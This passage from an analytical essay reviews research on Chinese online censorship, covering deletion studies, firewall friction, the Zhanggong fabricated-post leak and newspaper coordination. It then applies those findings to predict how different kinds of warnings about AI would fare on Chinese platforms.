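The 2014 experiment provides a partial answer. King and colleagues found no large penalty for criticism about a new tax on rents, fines for driving through yellow lights, or a corruption investigation into a vice governor. The government might hold a consultation on the first two, but the investigation is not a draft policy. Tolerance therefore seems to extend somewhat beyond official requests for comment. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate penalty for unsolicited criticism. The best test would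 be to post the same complaint about the same policy during a consultation and again after it closed.

### Names, dates and conflicts

Tai and Fu (2020), in *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point*, asked what distinguishes censored articles from those left up when both are on the same subject and from the same account. They studied WeChat public accounts, which are hard to monitor because search engines do not index them. Fu (2021), in *A Systematic Analysis of Social Media Censorship in China*, explains that the team collected articles by running the app on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. From 751 accounts, they matched 2,280 censored articles with 2,280 that had stayed up, based on account and topic.

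To find out which terms were typical of censored articles, they calculated each term's relative risk:

relative risk = frequency in censored articles / frequency in surviving articles

As a hypothetical example, if a company's name appeared in 60 of the censored articles and 20 of the uncensored ones, its relative risk would be 3. In the study, articles were more likely to be censored if they had more specific terms, such as the name of a company in a trade dispute, the exact date of an event, or the university involved in a sexual harassment accusation.

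Tai and Fu explain this with the game theory idea of a focal point, something that helps people coordinate without talking to each other. For example, two strangers who have to meet in New York without agreeing on a place may both go to Grand Central Station, because each expects the other to think of it. A name or date in an article might coordinate public anger in the same way. An article that names a university where harassment took place gives readers a specific target for their anger, which an article about harassment at universities in general does not.

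Conflict was the other sign that an article might be censored. In a collection of articles on international trade, censors removed some that described disputes, even when they took China's side. One censored article had a title sarcastically "thanking" Donald Trump. This resembles the deletion of praise in the 2013 study. The focal-point account in some ways extends the mobilisation theory, since both are about what might bring people together, but Tai and Fu apply the idea to articles that don't mention a crowd or a protest.

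Because the team matched articles by topic, the study can't show how much topic matters. It also can't show how likely an ordinary article is to be censored, because it compares equal numbers of censored and surviving articles. Specific articles may also be more informative or more widely read than vague ones, and censors may have been reacting to that.

### Attacks on leaders and the Party

Other studies distinguish between kinds of criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) separates performance challenges, which complain that the government has failed to provide something, from political challenges, which question the Party's leading role. In a survey experiment, about 60 media professionals judged material that varied in these two respects. They tended to tolerate performance challenges and block political ones, and they were far more likely to censor material that contained both.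 For instance, a complaint about polluted water would usually pass unless it blamed one-party rule. The result is tentative because the sample was small and people may act differently at work than in a survey.

*Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (Yan and Li 2023) uses a second, much larger leak, the database of a leading website that republishes essays by Chinese intellectuals. It held 144,280 articles from 2000 to 2020, including 5,406 that the site had hidden from readers on official orders. Censors tended to remove individual articles that contradicted basic national policies, the official version of history or the values the state promotes. They removed everything by some authors, whatever the topic. An author's previous derogatory attacks on the Party's supreme leaders best predicted this blanket removal.

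These results conflict with several of the others. Yan and Li found little or no effect of an author's influence on blacklisting, and no evidence that censors preferred to remove specific articles. They suggest that the setting explains the difference. Long essays published under a real name can shape how educated people think about the country's future, while short social media posts are often anonymous and about the day's news. The articles had also appeared elsewhere before the site republished them, so earlier editors had probably filtered out much of the harshest writing. The database is good evidence about how the state treats public intellectuals, but weaker evidence about how it treats ordinary users' complaints on Weibo.

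Censors may apply a different rule to private conversation. Ji and Bowersox (2022), in *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain*, ran an experiment with semi-private messages on WeChat and found that censors treated criticism of the government and calls for collective action "with equal hostility". But they accept that censors are more likely to ignore criticism in public posts. They also found signs that people as well as software took part in the censorship. Surprisingly, then, criticism may be safer in front of a larger audience. One possible reason is that officials can learn from public complaints and answer them publicly, while criticism passed between acquaintances helps build the kind of network they fear.

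### Two cases from 2025

Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, reviews research on several countries and still treats the 2013 finding as the field's reference point. She adds that later studies found governments suppressing criticism that did not directly help anyone organise. Two episodes in China in late summer 2025 illustrate both points.

Residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province, protested in early August about the official response to a brutal case of teenage bullying that someone had filmed and posted online. Police beat protesters with truncheons and dragged some away. *Chatbots silent on Sichuan protests* (2025) reports that videos and comments about the protest quickly disappeared from social media, and that by 5 August Weibo was blocking searches about the incident.

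The mobilisation theory predicts this, but so do other theories. Many of the posts presumably criticised the police, and the subject had gone viral. A test would need a count of posts that defended the police. If those disappeared as quickly as the others, the case would support the 2013 finding specifically. Without that count, the case shows only that street protests still bring rapid censorship.

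The other case is the overheard conversation between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin a month later, in which Xi mentioned claims that people might live to 150. Law writes that the authorities asked media platforms to withdraw the video. Discussion of "150 years old" and related topics rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. Censors also suppressed private messages, including the WeChat joke about immortality. A second user tested the same phrase and found that WeChat censored it automatically.

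There was no crowd, organiser or demand, and a joke about a leader's lifespan does not help people organise a gathering. By contrast, after Xi's visit to the steamed bun shop in 2013, most of the critical posts that King and colleagues had copied stayed online. The later case fits a rule protecting leaders much better than it fits a rule against mobilisation.

This is still a single, unusual case. The conversation touched on allegations that China takes organs from prisoners by force and involved a foreign president at a military parade. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, and his essay gives no deletion rate to compare with earlier figures. Censors may have become less tolerant of jokes about Xi since 2013, or they may have treated this subject as exceptional. The order about Yang Lan shows that censorship without any threat of collective action predates 2025.

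### Automated moderation and the cost of deleting

Censors were selective partly because people had to do the work. Former Weibo censors told Reuters in 2013 that their department processed about 3 million posts a day. Without software to sort the posts first, that would have meant 20,000 for each of the 150 censors. A team that busy has to concentrate on the posts most likely to cause trouble.

A simple calculation shows what happens as software takes over more of the judging. Let *p* be the chance that a post causes trouble, *H* the harm if it does, *c* the cost of finding and judging the post, and *v* the value of leaving it online. Removing the post is worthwhile when

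*p* × *H* > *c* + *v*

Suppose *H* is 1,000 yuan, *c* is 2 yuan and *v* is 1 yuan. A post is then worth removing if its chance of causing trouble is above 0.3 per cent. If automation reduces *c* to almost nothing, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. A call to protest would be above both thresholds, but a joke with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing trouble would be worth removing only after automation. These numbers are invented, and no study cited here has estimated the real ones.

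The calculation also shows why automation need not lead censors to delete everything. Automation reduces the effort of deleting posts, which is one reason for restraint, but it does not change *v*, which includes the company's income from lively discussion and what the government can learn about people's complaints. Qin, Stromberg and Wu conclude from a large collection of Weibo posts that the government weighs threats to its stability against the usefulness of information from the public.

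Law describes several limits on the software. Machine-learning systems need examples of forbidden speech, but the more a state represses such speech, the less of it people write. Researchers call this the authoritarian data problem. Posts from foreign platforms can fill only part of the gap, because people there discuss politics in a different style, and foreign workers hired to write or label examples often do not understand Chinese users' slang and coded phrases. A sudden crisis could also overwhelm the remaining human reviewers. Law adds that it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's total spending on domestic security.

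Some of these limits are probably weakening. A company can describe a new kind of forbidden joke to a modern language model in a sentence or two, without first collecting thousands of examples. But somebody still has to notice the joke, so a new phrase may circulate for a few hours. Software can also remove harmless material. A filter that blocks a word for immortality during a political embarrassment may also stop a message about a fantasy novel.

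Control of chatbots, which many people in China now use to look things up, is also uneven. *Chatbots silent on Sichuan protests* reports that a company registering a new AI model must submit at least 10,000 unsafe keywords and update the list at least weekly. But it also reports that one chatbot, Kimi-K2, gave a detailed answer when asked about a driver who had deliberately hit a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang. The answer drew on WeChat articles that were no longer online.

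### Four rules that could be tested

The mobilisation rule has the strongest evidence, since it is the only one researchers have tested by random assignment on many public sites. The cases of Yang Lan and the 150 years show that it is incomplete. A rule protecting leaders and the Party explains the 150 years case well and the Yang Lan case fairly well, but most of the systematic evidence for it comes from a small survey and a website for intellectuals. The rules are compatible, and a famous writer who insulted Xi while announcing a march would break at least three of them. To tell the rules apart, researchers would need pairs of posts that differ in only one respect.

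| Rule | Testable sentence |
|---|---|
| Mobilisation | Of two equally critical posts, censors are more likely to remove the one about an event that is bringing people together outside state control, and they remove posts supporting the government on that event just as often. |
| Author's influence | Censors are more likely to remove a post, or report its author, when an account with many followers publishes it than when an obscure account publishes the same words. |
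| Consultation status | Censors are more likely to remove a criticism of a policy when the state has not asked for comments than when it has. |
| Leaders and the Party | Of two equally harsh posts that call for no action, censors are more likely to remove one that attacks the top leaders or the Party's right to rule than one that attacks a failed policy. |

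## Field experiments and leaked files: friction, flooding and the porous firewall

Friction or flooding can keep readers from a post that breaks none of these rules, and deletion records can't measure either. To study friction, researchers have lowered a barrier themselves, or waited for an event that changed people's reasons to cross it, and then looked at what people read. The best evidence on flooding comes from the leaked e-mails of one local propaganda office.

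### A tax on information

Getting past the Great Firewall is not very hard. The usual tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through a computer abroad. In the mid-2010s, such tools were free or cost up to about $25 a month. Roberts (2018), in *Censored*, argues that a porous firewall serves the government better than a perfect one would.

When the government blocks a site, a reader has to find a VPN, perhaps pay for it, and work through instructions that may be in a foreign language. Margaret Roberts calls this added effort and expense a "tax on information", and most people avoid it by reading something else.

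An obstacle stops fewer readers when they want the information more. Suppose 1,000 people want to read an article on a blocked site. To reach it, 900 would spend up to one minute, 80 up to ten minutes and 20 up to an hour. An obstacle that takes five minutes to get around leaves 100 readers. If an event makes the article worth ten times as much to everyone, the 900 will spend up to ten minutes each, and the same obstacle stops nobody. In economic terms, demand for information is usually elastic, meaning that a small increase in the time required drives away many readers, but it becomes less elastic in a crisis.

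The minority who take the trouble to get around the firewall are the people a total ban would annoy most. Roberts argues that the porous firewall also separates this sceptical, well-informed class from the public it would need to win over, and that the class is small enough for the authorities to watch and threaten.

A 2015 survey of urban residents supports her account. About 60 per cent of respondents had used the internet, and 52 per cent of those knew that the firewall existed and could be crossed. Only 5 per cent of all respondents had crossed it. The others mostly said they did not know how, found it inconvenient or had no reason to, and few mentioned fear. Respondents may have hidden fear from the interviewer, but those who had never heard of the firewall could hardly have feared crossing it or resented it.

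Deletion can work as friction too. Most readers never learn that a post has been deleted, but they find less to reply to, so the conversation ends sooner. Fewer moderators work at weekends, so posts written on a Friday tend to stay up longer, and Roberts found that discussion of sensitive events lasted longer when the events happened at a weekend.

### When people notice the censor

*Censored* also reports two experiments suggesting that visible censorship can backfire. In one, Roberts matched pairs of similar Weibo users who had written similar posts, only one of which censors had removed. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the same topic and to complain about censorship. Matching is weaker than random assignment, since the censored users may already have been a little more stubborn.

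The other experiment is less open to that objection because the researcher staged the censorship. People trying to read an article online saw a simulated notice that it was blocked. They were more likely than others to keep looking for material on the topic, and less likely to express support for internet regulation afterwards.

Neither experiment involved a serious threat. Losing a post is irritating but much milder than the message that made ProPublica's Weibo user stop naming officials. The results are therefore good evidence that mild, visible censorship can make an ordinary user persist, but they don't show how people react to threats.

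### Free access for students in Beijing

If the tax is what keeps people away from foreign news, abolishing it should send them there. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, which the American Economic Review published the following year, tested this on students at two universities in Beijing. One of the two is among the most selective in China and has a reputation as the most liberal. The researchers recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 without mentioning censorship, and set aside 331 who already used tools to cross the firewall. They randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups:

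| | No free access | Free access |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 185 students | 313 students |
| Encouragement | 328 students | 650 students |

The free access was an 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market, which took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and showed how differently foreign and Chinese outlets covered sensitive events. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in four quizzes, and the answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

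Access alone changed very little. Only 55 per cent of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, although 86 per cent of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated the subscription within a week. Even among the regular users, fewer than 5 per cent often read foreign news. They spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang could not see what students looked at within those four services, so students may have seen some political news there.

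The newsletters made no difference either, but the quizzes did. While the payments lasted, students who had activated the tool spent up to 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times site, compared with an average of only 12.9 minutes for the paper's paying subscribers in the United States. More importantly, the students kept reading until the experiment ended, more than a year after the last payment. Their reading time almost tripled in the week of December 2016 when Donald Trump spoke by telephone to Taiwan's president. Once the free subscription ran out, 23 per cent of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to renew it.

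Neither ignorance nor fear explains the low initial demand well. If students had not known that foreign news sites existed, the newsletters should have helped. If they had been afraid, $2.50 would probably not have changed their minds. Most participants who used the tool also visited pornographic sites with it, although they knew that it logged their activity. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, and found out only by reading it. They can't rule out that the quizzes just created a habit. Yang said in an interview with the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

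Reading foreign news also changed what students thought. Students who received both access and encouragement rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale than unexposed students did. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, against a base of 21 per cent, but no more likely to report taking part in protests. So the firewall seems to protect the government's standing, even though most of the students it blocked were not trying to get around it.

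Information did not spread far by word of mouth. A student who learned of a censored event from foreign news had about a 12 per cent chance of passing the knowledge on to a roommate without access. Chen and Yang used these results to simulate giving every student free access. The share able to answer a question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents on offshore wealth, rose by only 3 percentage points. When every simulated student also received the encouragement, 98 per cent knew the answer.

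The simulation holds the government's behaviour fixed, but a real attempt to give every student a VPN would surely provoke a response. The participants were students at an elite university, who are more curious than most people, so the experiment might overstate the effect of access. But many already knew something about censored events, which would make it understate the effect of reading. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in all groups.

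### The day Instagram disappeared

The students in Beijing gained access to services they had mostly lived without. On 29 September 2014, by contrast, the government blocked Instagram, which people in mainland China were using every day. It apparently wanted to keep out pictures of police using tear gas at protests that had begun in Hong Kong three days earlier. Mainland users had mostly been sharing photographs of ordinary life, and Instagram had no close Chinese substitute.

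In a 2018 study, William Hobbs and Roberts examined what these users did next, using posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The block cut the number of people in their sample who posted to Instagram each day from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining 53 per cent must have crossed the firewall. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes a discussion forum where, at one point on 29 September, users were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute.

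A VPN bought to reach Instagram also gives access to other sites the firewall blocks. New Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped more than 600 per cent the day Instagram was blocked, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts these new users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures. But within a day or two they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users, and views of blocked Chinese Wikipedia pages rose sharply, including those on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the defiance in the block-page experiment because these users wanted their photographs back and came across the politics by accident.

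The loss of Instagram, rather than the protests themselves, probably drove people to Twitter. Sign-ups from the mainland did not rise noticeably during the first days of the protests, only when Instagram was blocked, and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where interest in the protests was surely greatest.

The longer-term effect was mixed. VPN services began reporting disruption within weeks, and by January 2015 the government had made the firewall harder to cross. When the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked when the Twitter users discussing him in Chinese had joined. About three times as many as expected had joined in the week after the Instagram block. Total sign-ups had risen even more that week, so the average newcomer was less political than other users, but the newcomers were numerous enough that the block still enlarged the audience for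 news of a banned dissident.

### Information-seeking during the Covid-19 lockdown

A gateway to censored material can also open without a new block. On 23 January 2020 the authorities locked down Wuhan, the city where Covid-19 first appeared, after local officials had been slow to report the outbreak. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tracked how traffic across the firewall changed in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*.

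The number of people posting to Twitter in Chinese from the mainland rose by up to 40 per cent, then settled about 10 per cent above its old level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number doubled and was still at that level a month later. If the long-term rise applied to all of an estimated 3.2 million mainland users, Twitter gained about 320,000 people. Daily views of Chinese Wikipedia, which the government had blocked since 2015, rose from 12.8 million in December to 14.7 million between mid-February and the end of April.

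To find out whether the newcomers wanted more than news about the virus, the researchers sorted popular Twitter accounts into six groups and compared their new followers from the mainland with those from Hong Kong, where the firewall did not apply. Relative to Hong Kong, mainland follower growth was higher for citizen journalists and political bloggers, activists, and international news agencies. It was only slightly higher for state media, and lower for entertainers. By the end of the lockdown, citizen journalists and political bloggers had about 3.6 times as many followers as Chang and colleagues would otherwise have expected. Nearly nine in ten new mainland followers of these sensitive accounts still followed such accounts a year later.

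On Chinese Wikipedia, views of pages about current leaders rose 86 per cent more than views of the rest of the site. Views of pages about past leaders rose 42 per cent more, and views of pages that the firewall had once blocked individually rose 15 per cent more. The researchers looked for the same pattern in countries with early outbreaks where people could read Wikipedia freely. Relative interest in past leaders fell on the Persian and Russian versions but rose by 21 per cent on the German version and 17 per cent on the Italian, so some people seem to read more about history during a crisis even in a democracy. The Chinese increase was roughly twice as large, a difference of degree that is still consistent with a gateway effect.

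Wikipedia doesn't record which country a reader is in, so some of the page views came from Chinese speakers abroad. The Twitter figures are better on this point because they cover users who attach their location to posts, though those users are a small and perhaps unusual group. Neither source shows what the newcomers concluded. Chang and colleagues point out that anyone who crossed the firewall in 2020 also found plenty of bad news about how the United States was handling the virus.

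### The limits of friction

In all three studies, how well friction worked depended on how much people wanted the blocked material. Beijing students ignored a free tool until somebody gave them a reason to use it. Instagram users wanted their friends and photographs back, and people in Hubei wanted to know whether they were in danger. Friction fails when demand jumps or when a service people value is blocked, and it tends to fail for all blocked material at once, because the same VPN gives access to all of it.

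Even then, censorship failed only partly. Almost half the Instagram users gave up, and 320,000 new Twitter users is a small number in a country with more than 700 million people online. The government can also make the firewall harder to get around, as it did in the months after the Instagram block.

People in China are unlikely to install a VPN to read a typical essay about superintelligence, and they may not need one, since many Western essays on AI are openly available there. Friction matters more for material that has no permitted Chinese version, such as foreign reporting on an AI accident that domestic media left out. If such an accident frightened people in China, they would have the kind of motive to get around the firewall that people in Hubei had in 2020.

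### E-mails from a district propaganda office

Flooding, like friction, works because readers have little time. For years people assumed that the government did this by paying commenters to argue with its critics. The commenters were nicknamed the "50c party" after a rumour that they earned 50 Chinese cents a post. Nobody could check, because they posed as ordinary citizens.

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of e-mails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Commenters had been sending copies of their posts to the office to claim credit for finishing their assignments. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from these e-mails. Over 99 per cent came from more than 200 government offices, including the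 tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. There was no sign that anyone received 50 cents, or any extra pay, for the work, which was probably part of their job.

Native speakers sorted a random sample of 200 posts by content. They found no arguments with critics of the government and no taunting of foreign countries. Most posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, inspirational slogans or simply "I love China". Software trained on hand-sorted examples then estimated the share of each category in the whole archive.

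The team checked whether the commenters had also posted arguments but reported only their cheerful posts. It downloaded the nearly 168,000 available posts from the 498 Weibo accounts named in the e-mails and estimated that only 6 per cent were argument.

To look beyond Zhanggong, the team needed a way to recognise such accounts without leaked e-mails. Many of the known accounts existed almost only for this work, and the team found it could identify them well enough by checking whether they had commented on or forwarded a post from the local government's Weibo account and had ten followers or fewer. The team applied this rule in 100 randomly chosen counties. The table compares the results with a sample of posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party.

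| Kind of post | Posts by accused users | Leaked Zhanggong posts | Suspected accounts in 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerleading | 5% | about 80% | 64% |
| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Factual reports on government activity | 8% | few | 18% |
| Argument with critics | 36% | almost none | 4% |
| Taunts at foreign countries | 29% | almost none | 4% |

The rule might also have caught ordinary people who liked their county government. To check, the team sent private messages to a sample of the suspected authors, complimenting their writing and asking whether they had experience of online commenting or "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of those who replied, 59 per cent said yes. The team put the same question to authors named in the leaked e-mails, and 57 per cent said yes, against 19 per cent of ordinary Weibo users. Since only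 57 per cent of known commenters admitted it, 59 per cent is about what one would expect if nearly all the suspects were commenters too. The check is ingenious but imprecise, because only 6.5 per cent of those contacted replied and the team did not publish the sample size.

### The estimate of 448 million posts a year

King and colleagues estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million posts in 2013. The calculation scales up from the archive in five steps:

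1. The archive contains 30,215 posts from a single year, beginning in February 2013.
2. The team found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that fitted the rule, of which 202 appeared in the archive. If the archive holds the same share of posts as of accounts, the district's total is 30,215 × 1,031 / 202, or about 154,000.
3. Zhanggong had roughly 290,000 internet users, which gives 0.531 fabricated posts per user.
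4. At the same rate, Jiangxi province would have produced 10.65 million posts.
5. Dividing by the province's internet users and multiplying by China's 618 million gives 448 million.

Steps 4 and 5 are inconsistent, because step 4 implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi and step 5 divides by 14.68 million. If both steps used the same number, it would cancel out, and the national total would be 0.531 × 618 million, or about 328 million. Step 2 is also weak, since accounts of the type it counts produced fewer than 2 per cent of the leaked posts. Every step after step 3 assumes that one district, with an unusually rich revolutionary history, is typical of the country. An estimate of hundreds of millions of posts a year is safer than the exact figure.

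Slightly more than half of the posts went to government websites. The paper estimates that the other 212 million were scattered among about 80 billion posts on commercial sites. That is fewer than one in 300. The paper's own figure of one in 178 seems to include the posts on government sites. If the posts on commercial sites had been spread evenly over the year, they would have been almost invisible.

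### Timing and purpose

The Zhanggong posts came in bursts. The clearest case followed deadly riots in Shanshan, a county in Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013. At 5.30 one afternoon the district office circulated an e-mail highlighting three popular posts about the violence. By 8 o'clock it was reporting to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", Xi Jinping's slogan for national revival. None of them responded to what people were saying about Xinjiang. Another burst, of 3,500 posts on good government and people's livelihoods, came just after an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, the regional capital.

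King and colleagues conclude that the purpose is to distract people from events that could lead to collective action. Distraction has advantages over rebuttal, which keeps people talking about the subject and may make the other side angrier. Distraction also leaves genuine complaints in place for the leadership to read.

The purpose of the other bursts is less clear. By far the largest, with more than 18,000 posts, came during the Qingming festival, when Chinese families tend their relatives' graves. King and colleagues note that officials regard the festival as a likely time for protest, partly because people may also remember those killed in 1989. But it is also the obvious day for a propaganda office to honour martyrs. Other bursts accompanied a Party plenum, local political meetings and the new Martyrs' Day holiday. An office that simply followed the official calendar would have produced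 much the same pattern. Bored employees with a quota might well choose slogans over arguments. The Shanshan e-mails are good evidence of deliberate distraction in that case, but they don't show why most of the posts were written.

The study also didn't measure whether the posts distracted anyone. A comment about heroes on a county government's website can't do much to affect a conversation on Weibo, but a few hundred posts within two hours might push a local story down the page in a small city's forum.

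### Coordinated newspapers

The Party can also flood without using false identities, by instructing Chinese news outlets on which stories to cover and how. To look for the effects of these instructions, Roberts collected newspapers' online editions for *Censored* and used software to measure how similar their articles were. She then compared the near-identical articles with leaked propaganda directives. She found that newspapers coordinated their coverage particularly at sensitive times and on sensitive subjects.

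This method needs the directives because newspapers everywhere print the same agency copy. If thirty Chinese papers carry the same Xinhua article about a new robot factory, their editors may have been ordered to run it, or they may have just needed to fill space. A directive issued the day before would show that they were ordered to. Without one, a researcher can at least check whether identical articles become more common when the authorities have something to hide.

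### Telling a flood from a fashion

Researchers can find no directive behind most flooding, and they can tell little from the posts themselves about who wrote them. King and colleagues mention unpaid patriots who defend the government, known as the "bring your own grain" party, and a commercial "water army" that companies hire to post about their products. Either group could write exactly what a tax official in Zhanggong wrote. An earlier team that searched Weibo with statistical methods, but without leaked e-mails, found no evidence of large-scale government commenting.

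Ordinary users are not good at spotting 50c commenters either. The people they accused of belonging to the 50c party included a former chief economist of the World Bank, a comedian, and a blogger who criticised the government on a site hosted abroad. They looked for people who argued, which the real commenters rarely did.

Enthusiasm about AI would be especially hard to classify. Suppose Weibo fills with cheerful posts about Chinese self-driving technology in the week after a fatal robotaxi crash. To bury the news, officials might have ordered the posts, or the manufacturer might have paid for them without state involvement. A product launch might also have fallen in the same week, or people proud of the technology might have defended it. The posts could look identical in all four cases, and a search for copied text would miss many of them now that a language model can word each one differently.

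To identify flooding with any confidence, a researcher would need evidence from outside the posts, such as a leaked order, a report claiming credit for the work, or accounts traceable to government offices. Timing also helps if a burst of posts follows an unexpected event within hours and is about something else, as happened after the Shanshan riots. Without any of this evidence, a large volume of optimistic material about AI shows only that many people in China had some reason to write it.

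## What the findings predict for each kind of AI warning

None of these studies tested warnings about AI, so predictions about such warnings have to rest on rules that researchers found for other topics. Four of the rules concern deletion: mobilisation, the author's influence, whether the state has asked for comments, and protection of leaders and the Party. The fifth, friction and flooding, concerns whether readers come across a post at all.

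### Five theories applied to five kinds of warning

The simplest case is a post by an ordinary Weibo user with a few hundred followers, on a day when no AI accident or protest is in the news. The table below shows what should happen to that post under each theory alone.

The findings suggest that censors would leave up a post by the illustrator who lost her job to a system trained on her drawings, but that it should be hard to find. The collective action theory predicts that censors will leave it alone because nobody is gathering over her case, and the influence theory predicts the same because she has too few followers. She is criticising an employer rather than a policy, so it makes no difference whether the state has asked for comments, and she doesn't mention the Party. But a platform can easily keep a gloomy post about work out of recommended feeds (friction), and cheerful posts about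 AI may crowd it out (flooding).

The fourth kind of warning takes up two rows, because some theories treat criticism of a policy differently from an attack on the Party.

| Kind of warning | Collective action | Author's influence | Consultation status | Leaders and the Party | Friction with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Abstract warnings of superintelligence | left alone | left alone | left alone | left alone | left alone |
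| 2. Warnings aimed at foreign companies or governments | left alone | left alone | left alone | left alone | left alone |
| 3. Complaints about jobs or products | left alone; deleted if the victims organise | left alone; deleted if the author is famous | left alone | left alone | hard to find |
| 4a. Criticism of Chinese AI policy | left alone | left alone; deleted if the author is famous | left alone during public comment; deleted at other times | left alone | hard to find |
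| 4b. Naming the Party as a danger | left alone | left alone; deleted if the author is famous | deleted | deleted | hard to find |
| 5. Calls to gather, strike or protest | deleted | left alone; deleted if the author is famous | deleted | left alone | hard to find |

The theories describe tendencies, which the table simplifies into definite outcomes. Even outside volume bursts, censors in 2011 deleted 3 to 5 per cent of posts, so a warning marked "left alone" has about that chance of being deleted, and one marked "deleted" has a much higher chance.

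Two columns need some interpretation. In Weibo's logs from 2012, a post's subject made no significant difference to whether the company reported its author. Taken literally, this would make every row in the influence column the same. But censors presumably don't report a celebrity for a harmless post, so the table assumes that fame multiplies a risk the post already carries. The consultation column still predicts that censors will delete calls to gather, because Gueorguiev and Malesky wanted a more cautious version of the collective action thesis and did not reject it.

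Only the consultation column, taken alone, supports the common guess that censors allow talk of superintelligence but suppress policy criticism and calls to protest. Even that column supports it only when no comment period is open.

### Why abstract warnings should survive

The invented warning that "we may not get a second try" names no official, company or town, so a reader who believes it has nobody nearby to blame. The reader also has nowhere to go. People who believed the salt rumour of 2011 went to particular shops, but superintelligence has no physical location and nothing on sale protects against it.

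The danger also has no fixed date, so even someone who expects it within five years has no reason to leave work today. Most readers of such posts already follow technology closely, and a small specialist audience is unlikely to produce a volume burst. An official would expect little harm from these posts because the chance of trouble is small and few people read them.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent in the 2011 data. After the Fukushima accident China put its nuclear programme on hold, and King and colleagues list the resulting discussion among the events with the lowest censorship magnitude. The rush to buy salt, which followed the same accident, had one of the highest. People could discuss the dangers of a technology but not a rumour that was sending crowds to the shops. The precedent is imperfect because the government had itself paused the nuclear programme, so anyone worried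 about reactors was agreeing with it, whereas it has not paused AI.

Abstract warnings should therefore survive on nearly every account of censorship. For the same reason, their survival can't show which account is right.

### Foreign targets and lost jobs

Warnings about foreign companies should be almost as safe. Censors seem to tolerate even news of protests when they happen abroad. Koetse (2026) found protests in France among the top trending topics on Weibo and the video app Kuaishou throughout one week. The exception is the kind of nationalism that has led to protests before. A post that says Silicon Valley is gambling with everyone's lives should stay up, but one that urges readers to take that message to an American consulate counts as a call to protest.

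Complaints about lost jobs are less safe from censorship. On 22 September 2025 the CAC announced a campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions". The same day Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers, lost all his accounts. The authorities gave no reason, but Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, thinks it was probably because Zhang often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find work. Wang also reports that the campaign's vague criteria led platforms to hide or delete posts indiscriminately, which is why the table lists an ordinary user's complaint as hard to find.

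Job loss from AI is not itself a taboo subject. Huanqiu, the website of the state newspaper Global Times, answered a Western forecast of mass unemployment from AI by pointing to unemployment insurance, retraining and new kinds of work. A government that wanted silence on the subject would probably not want its media to describe the forecast, even to rebut it. But complaints about a company can turn into a group's dispute with it. In 2011 a copyright lawsuit against Baidu was among the most heavily censored events, probably because it united many aggrieved people against one firm. Illustrators who complain separately about the same AI company should be safer from censorship than those who sue it together.

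### The missing premise about policy criticism

It is tempting to cite the collective action finding as a reason to expect that censors remove criticism of AI policy. Set out in steps, the finding leads elsewhere:

1. Censors remove posts about events that are bringing people together outside state control.
2. Criticism of AI policy does not usually bring anyone together.
3. Therefore censors usually leave criticism of AI policy alone.

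The examples in the 2013 study support this conclusion. In one post that survived, a blogger called the one-child policy "the brutal policy that farmers hated the most". That policy was far more central to the state than any rule about AI models, and it affected far more people. If censors tolerated that post, the collective action theory gives no reason to expect them to remove a complaint about lax AI testing. To predict removal, we have to add a premise, and there are at least four candidates.

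Fear of punishment is one possible reason people don't criticize AI policy on the Chinese internet. When Zhang Xuefeng's accounts came back after a month, he told viewers that every university subject had great potential. If fear is the reason, researchers should find few critical posts and few deletions.

Censors may also decide what to delete based on the author's influence. If so, they would delete a well-known professor's complaint but leave up a student's word-for-word copy. Most criticism would remain online, but most readers would never see it, because censors would have removed it from the accounts with large audiences.

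Another possible premise is that censors protect the Party more closely, treating an attack on AI policy as an attack on the leaders behind it. Shao tested a version of this in the survey of media professionals, using descriptions of events that differed in one detail. In one pair, a corrupt official was either the head of a provincial department or a minister in the central government. Respondents rated from one to seven how sensitive each event would be to publish. A stronger challenge to the Party raised the rating by 1.26 points, and potential for collective action raised it by 1.50.

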